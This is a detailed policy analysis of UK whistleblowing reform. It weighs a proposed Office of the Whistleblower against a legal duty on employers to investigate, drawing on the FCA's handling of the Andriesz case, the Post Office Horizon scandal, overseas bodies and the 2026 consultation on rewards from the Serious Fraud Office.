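In WhistleblowersUK's *Hillsborough Law makes an Office of the Whistleblower more important than ever* (2025), Iain Mitchell KC, who chairs the group's legal panel, writes that the UK "has no proper law of Whistleblowing". He means that the existing law is a branch of employment law, so it leaves out people who aren't workers. He welcomes the Hillsborough bill's definition of a whistleblower as anyone whose disclosure would qualify if a worker had made it. But the bill protects these people only through public authorities' codes of ethics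 and provides no means of enforcing those codes.

That definition also shows that Parliament can widen the law in one sentence, without creating an Office. But the people newly protected would need somewhere to seek a remedy. An employment tribunal would be an odd place to hear the case of a woman banned from visiting her mother in a care home because she complained about the food. The ordinary civil courts could hear it, but she would probably need a lawyer. An Office that investigated such cases free of charge would fill that gap.

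The objection is that the duty would reach too far. If a supermarket dropped a supplier who had reported it for mislabelling meat, the supermarket might have to prove that it had found a better price elsewhere. Companies constantly make such decisions and seldom keep evidence of their reasons. Justin Madders's worry about "unintended consequences" applies more to suppliers than to job applicants or charity trustees, whose position is close to that of workers. Parliament could start with applicants and trustees and see how many claims followed.

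### One place to go

Whistleblowers often reach the right body late. The Children's Commissioner, a prescribed person, describes people who come to its office "as a final resort" after raising a concern many times and feeling that no one was listening. Others contact a regulator that has no power over their concern. National Law Review quotes Grant Thornton as saying that regulators have "non-existent mechanisms for coordination and collaboration", and argues that an Office with proper procedures could take on cases that span several industries.

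A much smaller body could do much of the proposed Office's work. With a website, a telephone line and perhaps twenty staff who knew the remits of all the prescribed persons, it could send most reports to the right place. But it could not easily notice that a worker in Leeds and a contractor in Swansea had reported the same fault unless it kept the reports and had somebody to study them.

If the Office held whistleblowers' records centrally, a single leak could expose people in every industry, not just those who had contacted one regulator. An employer with something to hide would have good reason to try to access those records. Supporters of a central body rarely discuss this risk.

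### How regulators treat whistleblowers now

Grant Thornton describes the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) as one of the few regulators with a clear mandate to investigate retaliation, which should make it one of the best for a whistleblower to deal with. But it has faced years of complaints about its own conduct.

In August 2024 a former employee publicly alleged that the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, had failed to keep their identity confidential. A second former employee then made a similar allegation, according to the FCA's *Senior independent director review into whistleblowing concerns*. Richard Lloyd, a member of the FCA's board, reviewed both cases. Brown's *FCA pledges to 'further strengthen' whistleblowing policy* reports that Lloyd concluded Alder had not followed the procedure "to the letter", but had tried to ensure that the concerns were acted on.

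Outsiders complained too. City AM's *FCA ‘strengthens’ internal whistleblowing policy after backlash* reports that a group of MPs called the FCA's treatment of whistleblowers "alarming". Whistleblowers had told the MPs that the regulator failed to investigate what they reported and in some cases actively harmed them. The FCA still received a record 322 reports from outside in a single quarter.

The FCA defended itself in a statement quoted in a freedom of information request that it published (FCA, 2026). It said that a trained team takes reports in confidence, that the allegations were "historic", and that it had since improved how it manages cases.

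The death of Simon Andriesz made that defence harder to sustain. Andriesz, a former Wall Street broker who took his own life, had spent years asking the FCA for protection, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Whistleblower’s death leads to day of reckoning for UK regulator*. Law360's *MPs Call For Whistleblower-Handling Probe As AGM Hijacked* reports that a group of MPs called for an independent investigation on 6 October 2026, the day of the FCA's annual public meeting. The subject also dominated the meeting itself, according to Investment Week's *FCA annual meeting dominated by whistleblower handling criticism* (2026). A week later the Commons Treasury Committee pressed the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, about a planned review, as reported in Investment Week's *Treasury Committee probes FCA leadership on whistleblower enquiry and Palantir relationship* (2026).

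The FCA published the terms of that review on 2 November. EconoTimes' *FCA Expands Andriesz Whistleblower Review, Sets Spring 2027 Report* (2026) says the review will examine how the regulator handled Andriesz's reports, including his concerns about retaliation, from 2017 or earlier up to 2026. It will also assess whether the FCA met its legal duties and followed its own procedures. Lea Paterson, a non-executive director of the FCA, is leading the review, which her fellow non-executives commissioned. She will give a progress update in January 2027 and a final report in the spring. The government's consultation on whistleblowing closes on 8 January, so respondents won't have her findings.

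Paterson sits on the board of the organisation she is reviewing, as Lloyd did, though she may well be rigorous. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that there have been calls for an external inquiry. An independent Complaints Commissioner already looks at complaints about the financial regulators, but can only make recommendations. An Office with authority over regulators could have taken up Andriesz's complaint while he was alive.

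The same history gives some reason to doubt that a new Office would do better. The FCA had a mandate, a budget and specialist staff. An Office would deal with many of the same people, who are often distressed and have already been treated badly, and confidentiality would often stop it from telling them what it was doing.

Nobody knows how typical the FCA is. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into whistleblowing in the civil service* (2023), which looks at departments as employers and not at regulators, found that nobody in government centrally collected whistleblowers' complaints of victimisation. In about 65% of the 78 anonymous cases with a recorded reason for anonymity, the reason was fear of reprisals. Protect's *Public Office Accountability Report Stage Briefing* (2026) says that 67% of the central and local government workers who call its advice line report being dismissed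 or victimised, or resigning, after they blew the whistle. People who are treated well have little reason to call, so the share among all government whistleblowers is presumably lower. Requiring public bodies to count these complaints would be useful with or without an Office.

### Fairness to the accused

Most investigations of whistleblowers' reports do not find wrongdoing. Civil service bodies recorded 939 concerns between 2019–20 and 2021–22, according to the National Audit Office, and about 12% of the completed investigations found wrongdoing. If the Office investigated 4,900 reports a year, a tenth of what prescribed persons recorded in 2021–22, at that rate it would find wrongdoing in about 590 cases and none in about 4,300. The civil service bodies were investigating themselves, so an outsider might find more. But most of the people the Office investigated would probably still have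 nothing proved against them.

WhistleblowersUK's draft gives an employer a full appeal on the facts and the law. It keeps the 2022 bill's presumption of retaliation and doesn't expressly give anyone the right to answer before the Office orders redress, though courts would probably require a hearing because public bodies generally have to act fairly. A manager whom the Office criticised by name would be worse off than the employer, because he could appeal only if the Office had issued an order, notice or penalty to him personally, or if ministers extended the right.

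Like the 2022 bill, the draft lets the Office keep the penalties it imposes. WhistleblowersUK defends its funding plan by comparison with the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. But that regulator gets most of its money from fees paid by organisations that hold personal data, and its fines go to the Treasury. Keeping its fines would give the Office a financial incentive to impose them. If the Office needed 370 staff, the rough estimate for the 2022 bill, and each cost £70,000 a year with overheads, it would cost about £26 million a year, or less than £20 for each of the UK's roughly 1.4 million private employers. A small levy would be a better and steadier source of money than fines.

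Criminal offences raise a different problem, the higher standard of proof. The draft keeps the 2022 bill's prison sentences for retaliation. WhistleblowersUK also proposed a separate offence of interfering with another person's duty of candour. It argues that the whistleblower would become a witness instead of a claimant, and that a leader under suspicion could no longer hide behind the organisation. It thinks this would make it easier to prove why the whistleblower suffered. Investigators with police powers could obtain emails that Ellen could not. But they would have to prove the motive beyond reasonable doubt, and she already struggles to prove it on the balance of probabilities, which is a lower standard.

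The offences could also discourage managers from recording concerns. Once Ellen's production manager enters her email in a whistleblowing log, he has created evidence that he knew about it. If he could later be prosecuted for a bad decision about her shifts, he may prefer to call the email "feedback" and deal with it by phone. Some managers already have this incentive, because a tribunal claim also depends on what the employer knew, but the prospect of prison would make it much stronger. The draft makes it an offence to destroy documents after the Office has demanded them, but that doesn't help if nobody wrote anything down. Standards that required employers to log every concern would help, especially if a missing log counted against them.

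### Bodies that already exist

Scotland, the Netherlands and Ireland each have a body that does part of what the Office would do.

| Body | Who it covers | Investigates the wrongdoing? | Can order an employer to pay compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent National Whistleblowing Officer, Scotland (since 2021) | People who provide NHS services, including students and volunteers | Yes, normally after the NHS body has investigated | No |
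| House for Whistleblowers, Netherlands (since 2016) | Public and private sectors | Yes | No |
| Protected Disclosures Commissioner, Ireland (since 2023) | Public and private sectors | Mainly where no other body is suitable | No |

The Scottish officer is part of the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman. NHS bodies must follow national standards, which give them five working days to deal with a simple concern and normally twenty to investigate a harder one. A whistleblower who is still dissatisfied can go to the officer, who can examine the concern, how the NHS body handled it and how it treated the whistleblower. The officer makes recommendations and can report to the Scottish Parliament, but claims for compensation still go to an employment tribunal.

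Scotland's Independent National Whistleblowing Officer seems to receive only dozens of complaints a year, because NHS bodies handle most concerns themselves. This design avoids much of the duplication and lack of expertise that critics of an Office fear. But it operates in a single public service, with one set of standards, where inspection by an ombudsman is expected, so it is weaker evidence for a body that would have to deal with banks, building sites and food factories.

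The Dutch House is closer to what British campaigners want. One part of it advises whistleblowers and another investigates both wrongdoing and retaliation. It completed no investigations in its first year and a half. An official review by Maarten Ruys, a former senior civil servant, found an organisation in conflict over how to do its job, and its leadership changed. The House has since published investigations, but it finishes only a handful a year, while handling hundreds of requests for advice. Its conclusions do not bind employers.

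Kramer's 2022 bill would have given the British Office a year to open. Like the Dutch body, the Office would have combined advice with investigation, but it would also have handled fines, redress and prosecutions. The Dutch experience suggests that the Office would need much longer than a year to do all this competently. That experience also supports separating advisers from investigators, because investigators must be impartial.

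Ireland's Commissioner mainly forwards reports from people who do not know which body to approach, and deals with a report directly if no suitable body exists. Complaints of retaliation go to other bodies, chiefly the Workplace Relations Commission. Irish law also covers volunteers, shareholders and job applicants, and puts the burden of proof on the employer, but these protections do not depend on the Commissioner. Parliament could copy this arrangement quickly. It would help with misdirected reports and the gaps between regulators, but would do little for someone like Andriesz, whose complaint was about the right regulator itself.

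The Irish government is reviewing the system. *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that it will ask the public how the framework is working in practice. The review would be most useful to Britain if the government published what happened to the reports after the Commissioner passed them on.

Slovakia's office has the strongest power over employers of the four, but a government that dislikes how such power is used can try to replace the office. After the Slovak office fined the interior ministry over its treatment of protected police officers, parliament voted in December 2025 to replace the office, though the Constitutional Court suspended the law. A British Office could also have to fine the department that funds it. Fixed terms for its head and limits on the reasons for removal would therefore matter, but WhistleblowersUK's draft includes neither.

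### What ignored warnings cost

The main published figure is £426 million, which Protect (2025) attributes to three scandals: the Post Office's Horizon computer system, the collapse of the outsourcing company Carillion, and the murders for which the nurse Lucy Letby was convicted.

The estimate averages £142 million per scandal. At £26 million a year, an Office that prevented one loss of that size every five years would roughly pay for itself. The estimate also leaves out most of the victims' losses, since it counts only the cost to taxpayers. However, three disasters chosen with hindsight cannot show how often such losses happen, or how many warnings looked just as serious at the time but proved mistaken.

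An estimate like this also depends on assuming that somebody would have acted on the warning by a certain date, and that this would have stopped the loss. Protect must have counted only part of the Horizon bill, because the government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation by mid-2025. That is reasonable, since some of the harm came before anyone could have blown the whistle, but it makes the total sensitive to the chosen date.

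An Office of the Whistleblower may have little time to act. Emma Mercer, a finance executive at Carillion, questioned the company's accounting in the spring of 2017, and the company collapsed in January 2018. Carillion had signed its loss-making contracts before she raised her concerns. An Office might have exposed the problem a few months sooner and kept suppliers from extending more credit, but it could not have recovered the losses. In the Letby case, hospital consultants raised concerns many months before managers called the police. An Office could have called the police sooner, but how much harm that would have prevented depends partly on whether Letby's convictions are sound, which her lawyers have challenged.

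### The Post Office as a test

WhistleblowersUK cites the Post Office as its example, an unusually well-documented case. Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu built for the Post Office, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office itself brought.

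The group says that hundreds or even thousands of people at the Post Office and Fujitsu must have known of wrongdoing by 2010 but did not come forward. That number is a guess, and an engineer who fixed a software fault had no particular reason to know that a sub-postmaster was on trial because of it. Richard Roll, who worked on Horizon for Fujitsu in the early 2000s, spoke publicly about its faults only in 2015.

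The Post Office told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, and no regulator had an obvious duty to examine the software. If an Office had existed in 2003 and received complaints from thirty branches, it would have known that the Post Office's claim was false. This is probably the best argument for collecting reports in one place. The Office could then have demanded Fujitsu's error logs and asked whether the company's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. Sub-postmasters were self-employed and had little chance of protection under PIDA, but WhistleblowersUK's draft would have covered them.

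It might easily have failed. Each complaint would have come from someone the Post Office was accusing of theft, and computer records would have appeared to prove the accusation. Juries and judges heard the same denials and accepted the records. An official who had to filter out malicious complaints might have accepted them too, at least until the pattern was unmistakable.

By 2012 the Post Office had hired the forensic accountants Second Sight, who reported defects in Horizon the following year. The Post Office controlled their access to documents and ended their contract in 2015. It could not have dismissed the Office of the Whistleblower, and would have risked a penalty for refusing it information. But the Post Office could still have withheld a crucial document, a barrister's July 2013 warning that a Fujitsu expert had given unreliable evidence in its prosecutions, because the draft exempts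 legal advice from the Office's demands.

The High Court did not find Horizon unreliable until December 2019, six years after Second Sight's report. An Office opened in 2012 would have come too late to prevent most of the convictions, because the Post Office had largely stopped prosecuting by 2014. It might have saved several years of litigation, which the state-owned Post Office fought at public expense, and brought forward compensation for people who died waiting for it. An Office opened in 2003 could have prevented far more harm, if it had been effective. In either case, it would have had no power to stop a prosecution and would have had to persuade ministers or the courts to act.

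### Who supports what

WhistleblowersUK wants a free-standing Office that can investigate, order redress and prosecute. Its latest draft bill is more moderate than the one the Lords debated in 2022, because workers could still take claims to an employment tribunal. It would also protect someone who merely suspected wrongdoing.

Protect favours a smaller change. It came closest to choosing a model when it requested a Whistleblowing Commissioner in the joint letter of September 2025. When it supported an amendment to the Hillsborough bill in its January 2026 briefing, it called an external place to raise concerns "a sensible approach". Much of its campaigning has been about what employers must do. Protect says more than 240 peers backed an amendment it drafted, almost certainly the one on investigating disclosures that the Lords added to the Employment Rights Bill. Its *Impact Report 2025*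 (2026) also describes interventions in two court cases to shape how judges interpret the present law. A commissioner who enforced a duty on employers would fit that approach better than an Office that investigated concerns itself.

Francesca Titus, a partner at the law firm McGuireWoods, wrote in *The Times* in July 2025 that the bill for an Office was welcome but did not go far enough. She thought its penalties were too low given the risks whistleblowers take, and she also wanted financial incentives. Lawyers who act for employers have mostly talked about weak claims, and an Office that separated grievances from genuine disclosures might suit some of their clients.

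Employers' organisations seem to have taken little part in this argument. The few employers who spoke to Grant Thornton were divided. Employers would pay for an Office through fines or a levy, so more of them would presumably take a position if ministers proposed creating it.

Ministers have gone no further than Darren Jones's offer to look at the details. The web page for the October 2026 consultation, *Whistleblowing*, invites views on "options for reforms" and on rewards for reporting economic crime, but does not mention an Office.

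## A legal duty on employers to investigate

The main reform that needs no new public body would require employers to investigate what whistleblowers tell them. At present, if Ellen's production manager had deleted her email about the temperature logs and not changed her Saturday shifts, he would not have broken whistleblowing law, though he might have broken food safety law.

Parliament came close to changing this in July 2025, when Baroness Kramer pressed Amendment 96 to the Employment Rights Bill on the same day she held back her amendment for an Office of the Whistleblower. Amendment 96, as reproduced by Parallel Parliament, would have required ministers to make regulations obliging employers to take "reasonable steps to investigate" disclosures workers made to them under section 43C of the 1996 Act. The regulations would also have had to widen the circumstances in which dismissing a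 whistleblower is unfair.

### Which reports and which employers

Section 43C deals with disclosures to an employer, so the duty would arise only if a report met PIDA's conditions. Ellen's email easily meets them, but an email saying only that "hygiene here is a disgrace" does not, so the factory could ignore it, even though a two-minute conversation with the sender might have revealed the nine batch numbers.

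PIDA's conditions were designed for tribunals, which apply them months after a report is made, when they have the evidence. A manager often can't tell whether a worker's belief is reasonable without investigating, and a company that wanted to avoid investigating could have its lawyers argue that the report didn't qualify. It would be safer to apply the duty to any report that might qualify.

The section also covers some reports to an organisation other than the worker's own employer. The factory would probably have to investigate if a cleaning contractor's employee told it about the logs, but it would not have to if the self-employed delivery driver did.

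An employer would be covered if it met any one of four conditions:

- 50 or more employees
- turnover or a balance sheet total of at least £10 million
- operations in financial services
- other "vulnerabilities" to money laundering or terrorist financing

About 45,000 private companies have 50 or more employees. They make up about 3% of private employers but provide roughly half of private-sector jobs. Ellen's factory would be covered whatever its headcount because its turnover is £40 million.

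The last condition is the loosest. Stephenson Harwood's *The Employment Rights Bill* (2025), a law firm's note on the amendment, suggests this condition could cover every business subject to the Money Laundering Regulations, including accountants and estate agents. A two-partner accountancy practice might have a duty to investigate, while a care home with 45 staff and a turnover of £2 million would not. The conditions suit a law against fraud better than one that must also address physical danger.

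### What "reasonable steps" could mean

The amendment left the meaning of "reasonable steps" to statutory guidance, which ministers would have had to write. Employers already know the phrase from their duty to prevent sexual harassment. Brabners' *Whistleblowing sexual harassment a new era of protection from April 2026* explains that an employer must be able to point to practical measures, such as effective policies and clear reporting routes. But that duty concerns an employer's general arrangements, while guidance on investigations would have to cover who looks into a particular report, how quickly, and what they write down.

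In Ellen's case, someone from outside the production department could compare the nine logs with the thermometer's calibration certificate, ask who entered the figures, and hold back any of the meals still in the cold store. This would take perhaps a day. If a second thermometer turned up, the investigator could record this, tell Ellen and close the file. If not, the factory would need to interview people and call the Food Standards Agency.

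Investigating can also expose the whistleblower. If managers asked about those nine batches, the whole production team would realise that somebody had complained, and could guess who, because few people could have spotted the problem. The factory could hide the source by checking all its temperature records for the month as a routine audit. Good guidance would encourage this and allow an employer to wait a few days to arrange it if nobody was in danger.

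### Who would enforce the duty

Amendment 96 did not name a regulator, set a penalty or give workers a right to sue over a failure to investigate. Ministers would have had to settle these matters in the regulations, and lawyers might have disputed whether the amendment gave ministers the power to create penalties.

The harassment duty offers one model. A tribunal that upholds a harassment claim can increase the compensation by up to 25% if the employer failed to take steps to prevent harassment, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission can also take action itself. The full increase would add £4,075 to the £16,300 that Ellen gets for winning both her complaints. In the mixed-motive version of her case, where she gets £700 for the shifts, it would add £175 and a quarter of her award for injured feelings. The duty to investigate is mainly meant for workers whose employers ignore them but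 never punish them. Those workers would get nothing under this model, because there would be no award to increase.

Somebody has to be able to enforce the duty without waiting for a claim. Inspectors who already visit a workplace could ask to see its record of concerns. This would cost little, but many employers rarely see an inspector. One suggestion in the UK government's *Appendices A to K*, published with Grant Thornton's study, is to make it an offence for an organisation to lack reasonable procedures for receiving and responding to concerns. The Whistleblowing Commissioner that Protect, Parrhesia and WhistleblowersUK want could also enforce the duty, although that would mean creating a public body.

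### Similar duties in the EU and in finance

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 already obliges employers to follow up reports. The UK left the EU before the deadline for putting the directive into national law, and never adopted it. The nearest British equivalent is a set of rules that the FCA introduced in 2016.

| | Amendment 96 | EU Directive | FCA rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | Those meeting any of its four conditions | 50 or more workers; any size in finance and some other fields; most public bodies | Larger banks and building societies, insurers, the biggest investment firms |
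| Subjects | PIDA's list | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, which many countries have widened | Any concern about the firm's activities |
| Action required | "Reasonable steps to investigate" | "Diligent follow-up" | Assess the concern and escalate it where appropriate |
| Reply to the whistleblower | None | Acknowledgement within seven days, feedback within three months | Feedback where feasible and appropriate |
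| Enforcement | Not specified | Left mainly to each country | Financial regulators |

The Directive defines "follow-up" as assessing whether the allegation is accurate and, where relevant, dealing with the breach. It lets an employer close a case after a brief check, but the employer has to tell the whistleblower what it did and why. Compared with the Directive, the amendment's main weakness is that an employer could investigate properly and never tell the whistleblower, who would reasonably conclude that nobody had read the report.

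If the Directive's timetable had applied to Ellen's email of 14 September, the factory would have had to acknowledge it by 21 September and give her feedback by 21 December. It dismissed her on 13 November, more than five weeks before the feedback would have been due.

The Directive also protects whistleblowers who go public after reporting to their employer and then to an authority, if neither takes appropriate action in time. Employers therefore face a consequence for ignoring a report even if no inspector intervenes. British tribunals can already consider the employer's response when they decide whether it was reasonable to go to a journalist. Parliament could add a deadline so that workers know when they have waited long enough.

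There is little evidence yet on whether the Directive makes employers investigate better. Many countries implemented it late, and in March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay.

The FCA's rules apply to few of the firms it regulates, as Stephenson Harwood points out, whereas Amendment 96 would have covered every employer with operations in financial services. The FCA can at least fine a bank that breaks its rules. In 2018 the financial regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter about a senior colleague. Such interference in a whistleblowing case is much easier to prove than a half-hearted investigation.

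### From October 2024 to the Commons vote

The campaign for a duty began with a broader proposal. In October 2024, three former ministers, Robert Buckland (Conservative), Margaret Hodge (Labour) and Alistair Carmichael (Liberal Democrat), were backing an amendment supported by Protect (McCulloch, 2024, *Employment Rights Bill amendment could give whistleblowers extra protections*). The amendment would have protected more types of worker, set standards for all employers and made tribunal claims easier to prove. Hodge spoke only of compelling "larger employers" to investigate. Buckland argued that ignoring problems demoralises staff and harms productivity.

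The version of the duty that the Lords voted on applied mainly to larger employers. Michael Wills, a former Labour justice minister, drafted it with Protect's help. The former Conservative cabinet minister Nicky Morgan supported it, according to Protect's *Lords vote to introduce a duty to investigate whistleblowing*. Peers passed it by 248 votes to 150 on 16 July 2025. The division list in UK Parliament's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025) shows that 178 of the 248 were Conservatives. Their party had changed whistleblowing law little during its last decade in government.

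The clause then went to the Commons as Lords Amendment 46. MPs rejected it on 15 September by 312 votes to 176, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025). Beyond the Vote's *Employment Rights Bill* (2025) gives 314 to 178, evidently because it includes the two tellers on each side, who count the votes. Labour MPs voted almost unanimously to reject the clause, while the Conservatives, Liberal Democrats, Scottish National Party, Reform UK and Greens voted to keep it.

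The official reason, which Stephenson Harwood quotes, was that it was "inappropriate to make changes in the manner proposed" to whistleblowers' protections and employers' duties. This objection to the method had some merit. Ministers would have had six months to consult, write regulations and publish guidance. The regulations would then have become law unless either House voted them down. The amendment also didn't say how the test for unfair dismissal should change.

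But the government could have proposed its own version. Hansard (2025), the official record of debates, shows ministers offering replacements for several other Lords amendments that November. Protect's *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* says the government had already made clear it would overturn every Lords amendment it had not proposed itself, so the vote reveals little about what Labour MPs thought of the idea. Ministers also conceded in the debates that whistleblowing law was out of date and promised to review it eventually. They are now consulting on reform.

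The bill became law on 18 December 2025. If the amendment had survived, ministers would have had to make the regulations by 18 June 2026, about three months before Ellen sent her email.

### The Hillsborough law

Campaigners next turned to the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough law. The bill would require officials to be candid with inquiries, which helps only once somebody is investigating. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told MPs that it would cover some contractors, such as Fujitsu in the Post Office case. Fujitsu would have had to tell an inquiry the truth about Horizon, but the bill would not have made it investigate an engineer's warning in 2003.

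The Liberal Democrat MP Tessa Munt, vice-chair of WhistleblowersUK, made a similar criticism at the bill's second reading in November 2025. She said the bill had no mechanism for following up the wrongdoing that a whistleblower uncovers, as Hansard's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Debate* (2025) records. She also asked ministers to copy a provision from an earlier bill by the Labour MP Ian Byrne, which would have required public authorities' codes of ethics to recognise the need to protect whistleblowers. In committee that December, Byrne tried to toughen the clause on those codes so that they would "require" ethical conduct rather than set expectations, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 9* (2025).

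In January 2026 Protect backed two further amendments, neither of which would have required a department to investigate. According to Protect (2026), Amendment 3 would have required public authorities to ensure that officials could safely give information to an inquiry. Amendment 6 would have required their codes of ethics to name the bodies that whistleblowers could speak to in confidence.

A dispute over whether the bill should cover the intelligence services delayed it until July. MPs approved it unanimously on 14 July (Lawless, *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, 2026). That day they rejected an "Amendment 3" by 323 votes to 93 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*, 2026). This may have been the whistleblowing amendment, but the bill had moved into a new parliamentary session since January and the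 numbering could have changed.

The bill reached the Lords on 16 July. Peers examined it in committee in October, and it was still in the Lords in early December. ExecProsec's *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law*, a petition to extend the bill to MPs and peers, gives 7 December as the date of the next vote. The Commons will then have to consider any changes the Lords have made.

### Cost, paperwork and self-investigation

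The cost would probably be modest for most large employers. If each of the 45,000 companies investigated four more concerns a year, and each concern took two days of a manager's time at £250 a day, the total would be £90 million. These are guesses. For comparison, Acas (2026) puts the cost of formal disciplinary and grievance procedures at £2.36 billion a year. It also says that resolving problems informally costs a tenth as much, which is a good reason to let employers handle simple concerns with a quick check.

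Small firms have a stronger case than large ones for objecting to the duty. In a mortgage brokerage with twelve staff, the only person senior enough to investigate may be the owner, who may also be the person accused. The EU Whistleblower Directive lets companies with 50 to 249 workers share investigators, and British regulations could let smaller firms do the same through a trade body.

Some employers would do the minimum, but even a poor investigation leaves a record with a name and a date on it. If a manager at a food factory signed off the logs without asking for the calibration certificate, a tribunal or the Food Standards Agency could later see that. But a record is only useful if somebody outside the organisation reads it, and a company can commission a respectable review that avoids the main question. At the Countess of Chester Hospital, managers commissioned reviews after consultants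 raised concerns about Lucy Letby. The consultants complained that the reviews did not properly examine their suspicions, yet the hospital could well have argued that it had taken reasonable steps.

The hardest objection to answer is that employers would be investigating themselves. Musgrave (2026), in *Who controls the truth in a corporate investigation?*, accepts that companies have legitimate reasons to keep legal advice and investigation papers confidential, but asks whether there can be accountability without transparency. An employer that had its lawyers run the investigation could satisfy the duty and still keep the findings secret.

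Parliament could require someone from outside the organisation to handle allegations against senior staff. Jersey, which makes its own employment law, has moved in this direction. Its government says employees can now take concerns about senior officials to an independent body (Morris, *Whistleblowing arrangements "strengthened" following tribunal case*, 2026). The change followed embarrassing evidence in a former safeguarding official's tribunal case.

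A duty would also do little for people who don't trust their employer enough to report to it. Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office official, went to the BBC about the withdrawal from Afghanistan because she did not trust her department to investigate and could find nowhere outside the civil service to go. A tribunal later found that the department had unfairly dismissed her. Protect says the Civil Service Commission can consider only breaches of the civil service code and often sends cases back to the department concerned.

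### What each reform could fix

A duty on employers to investigate would cover far more concerns than an Office could. An Office with 370 staff might assess about 5,000 reports a year, whereas the duty would apply to every qualifying report in thousands of workplaces. Employers could also act faster. Staff at the factory know where its thermometer was on the nine dates and can stop a delivery within the hour, while an Office would have to write and ask. For the 40% of callers to Protect's advice line who say their employer ignored them, a duty with some enforcement looks like the more useful reform.

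A duty to investigate would not protect whistleblowers' jobs. The factory could investigate Ellen's email thoroughly, correct its records and still dismiss her for both her lateness and the email. An Office of the Whistleblower could order the factory to keep paying her in the meantime.

The duty would also fail where the employer is determined not to find out about wrongdoing. Most sub-postmasters were not workers, so their complaints about Horizon would not have triggered the duty, and a Post Office investigator would have started from the same faulty computer records. Only a body that received complaints from many branches could have seen the pattern. Simon Andriesz complained about the FCA, which was not his employer, so the duty would not have helped him either.

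Parliament could combine the duty with an Office of the Whistleblower. Employers would investigate first, and dissatisfied whistleblowers could then go to the Office. Whistleblowers could go straight to the Office in cases of danger, concealment or retaliation. The NHS in Scotland already works roughly like this. Such an Office would need far fewer investigators than one that took reports from everybody, and Parliament could introduce the employers' duty while still deciding whether to create the Office.

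## The 2026 consultation and payments for information

On 12 October 2026 ministers opened a public consultation on whistleblowing law, which runs until 8 January 2027. Their firmest proposal is to let the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes the biggest cases of fraud and bribery, pay people who report economic crime. They have not so far committed to an Office of the Whistleblower or to a duty on employers to investigate.

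### From strategy to consultation

The government published Grant Thornton's research in July 2025 but made no promises for some months afterwards. In November the minister Kate Dearden accepted that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as intended", as Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2025) records.

The government's Anti-Corruption Strategy followed in December. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025), ministers were exploring reform of the framework, possibly including financial incentives. *A price on information*, a briefing by the law firm Linklaters, adds that they gave themselves five years to consider the incentives. The charity Protect complained in *Failure to Back Whistleblowers Undermines New Anti-Corruption Strategy* that ministers had put off action on incentives until Jonathan Fisher KC finished his review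 of fraud law, and would not consider protection until 2027.

Fisher had been working on the question since the spring. LSE's *Government announce independent review of fraud offences by Dr Jonathan Fisher KC* (2025) shows that his remit included incentives for whistleblowers and for informants inside criminal networks. He delivered his report, the Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences' *Fraud in the Digital Age* (2026), in December 2025, the same month as the strategy, but the government did not publish it until 14 July 2026. The Law Gazette reports that the government first moved publication to May, then released it days before MPs left for the summer.

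By then ministers had brought their timetable forward. On 15 April 2026 they announced that they would consult on the whistleblowing framework "in the Summer", according to Parallel Parliament's *Disclosure of Information* (2026). The consultation opened in mid-October, later than announced but earlier than the strategy had promised.

Fisher made 47 recommendations. According to LSE's *Dr Jonathan Fisher KC* (2026), the government promised in its new fraud strategy only to consider them carefully. It has moved faster on rewards, opening a consultation on the design of a scheme three months after Fisher recommended one.

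### What ministers are asking

The business department, the Home Office, the Attorney General's Office and the SFO issued the consultation jointly. In one part, ministers ask how the whistleblowing rules in the Employment Rights Act 1996 are working and invite views on options for reform. Ward-Brennan (2026) reports in *'Moral hazard'* that ministers say they want a framework that is simple for workers and employers to use.

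In their public summary, ministers neither propose nor reject an Office of the Whistleblower or a duty to investigate. They also do not mention extending protection to people who are not workers, or anything specific to AI. Campaigners can ask for all of these under the general heading of reform, but they cannot tell from the summary which ones ministers favour.

The other part of the consultation covers the reward scheme and some related criminal offences. Ministers ask how to design the scheme, which suggests they have largely decided to introduce it.

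A separate consultation could also lead to wider whistleblowing protection. The same department opened it on 14 October to consider reforming employment status and strengthening protection for the self-employed (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Make Work Pay*, 2026). PIDA takes its basic definition of a worker from the 1996 Act. If Parliament widened that definition, the self-employed driver who delivers for Ellen's factory might gain whistleblowing rights without any change to whistleblowing law.

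### Who could claim an SFO reward

The SFO has no jurisdiction in Scotland, but under the proposal a person could qualify for a reward wherever they live and wherever the information comes from, according to the consultation page, *Whistleblowing*. An accountant in Geneva could therefore be paid for exposing a fraud in London, but might have no British employment rights if her employer then dismissed her.

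Most of the other terms are undecided. The Law Gazette reports that Fisher thought the SFO "best placed" to decide how to set the size of rewards and urged care over who should be eligible. Ministers are now consulting on eligibility and a cap.

It is unclear what the information must lead to. *UK backs SFO proposal to reward whistleblowers to curb economic crimes* (Hodge, 2026) describes rewards for information that leads to a corporate conviction. If the scheme required a conviction, it would exclude some of the SFO's largest cases, which ended in deferred prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, prosecutors suspend the charges, and the company pays a penalty and accepts conditions. Airbus agreed to pay the UK about €991 million this way in 2020 without being convicted. A whistleblower in such a case ought to qualify, since the public receives the money with or without a conviction.

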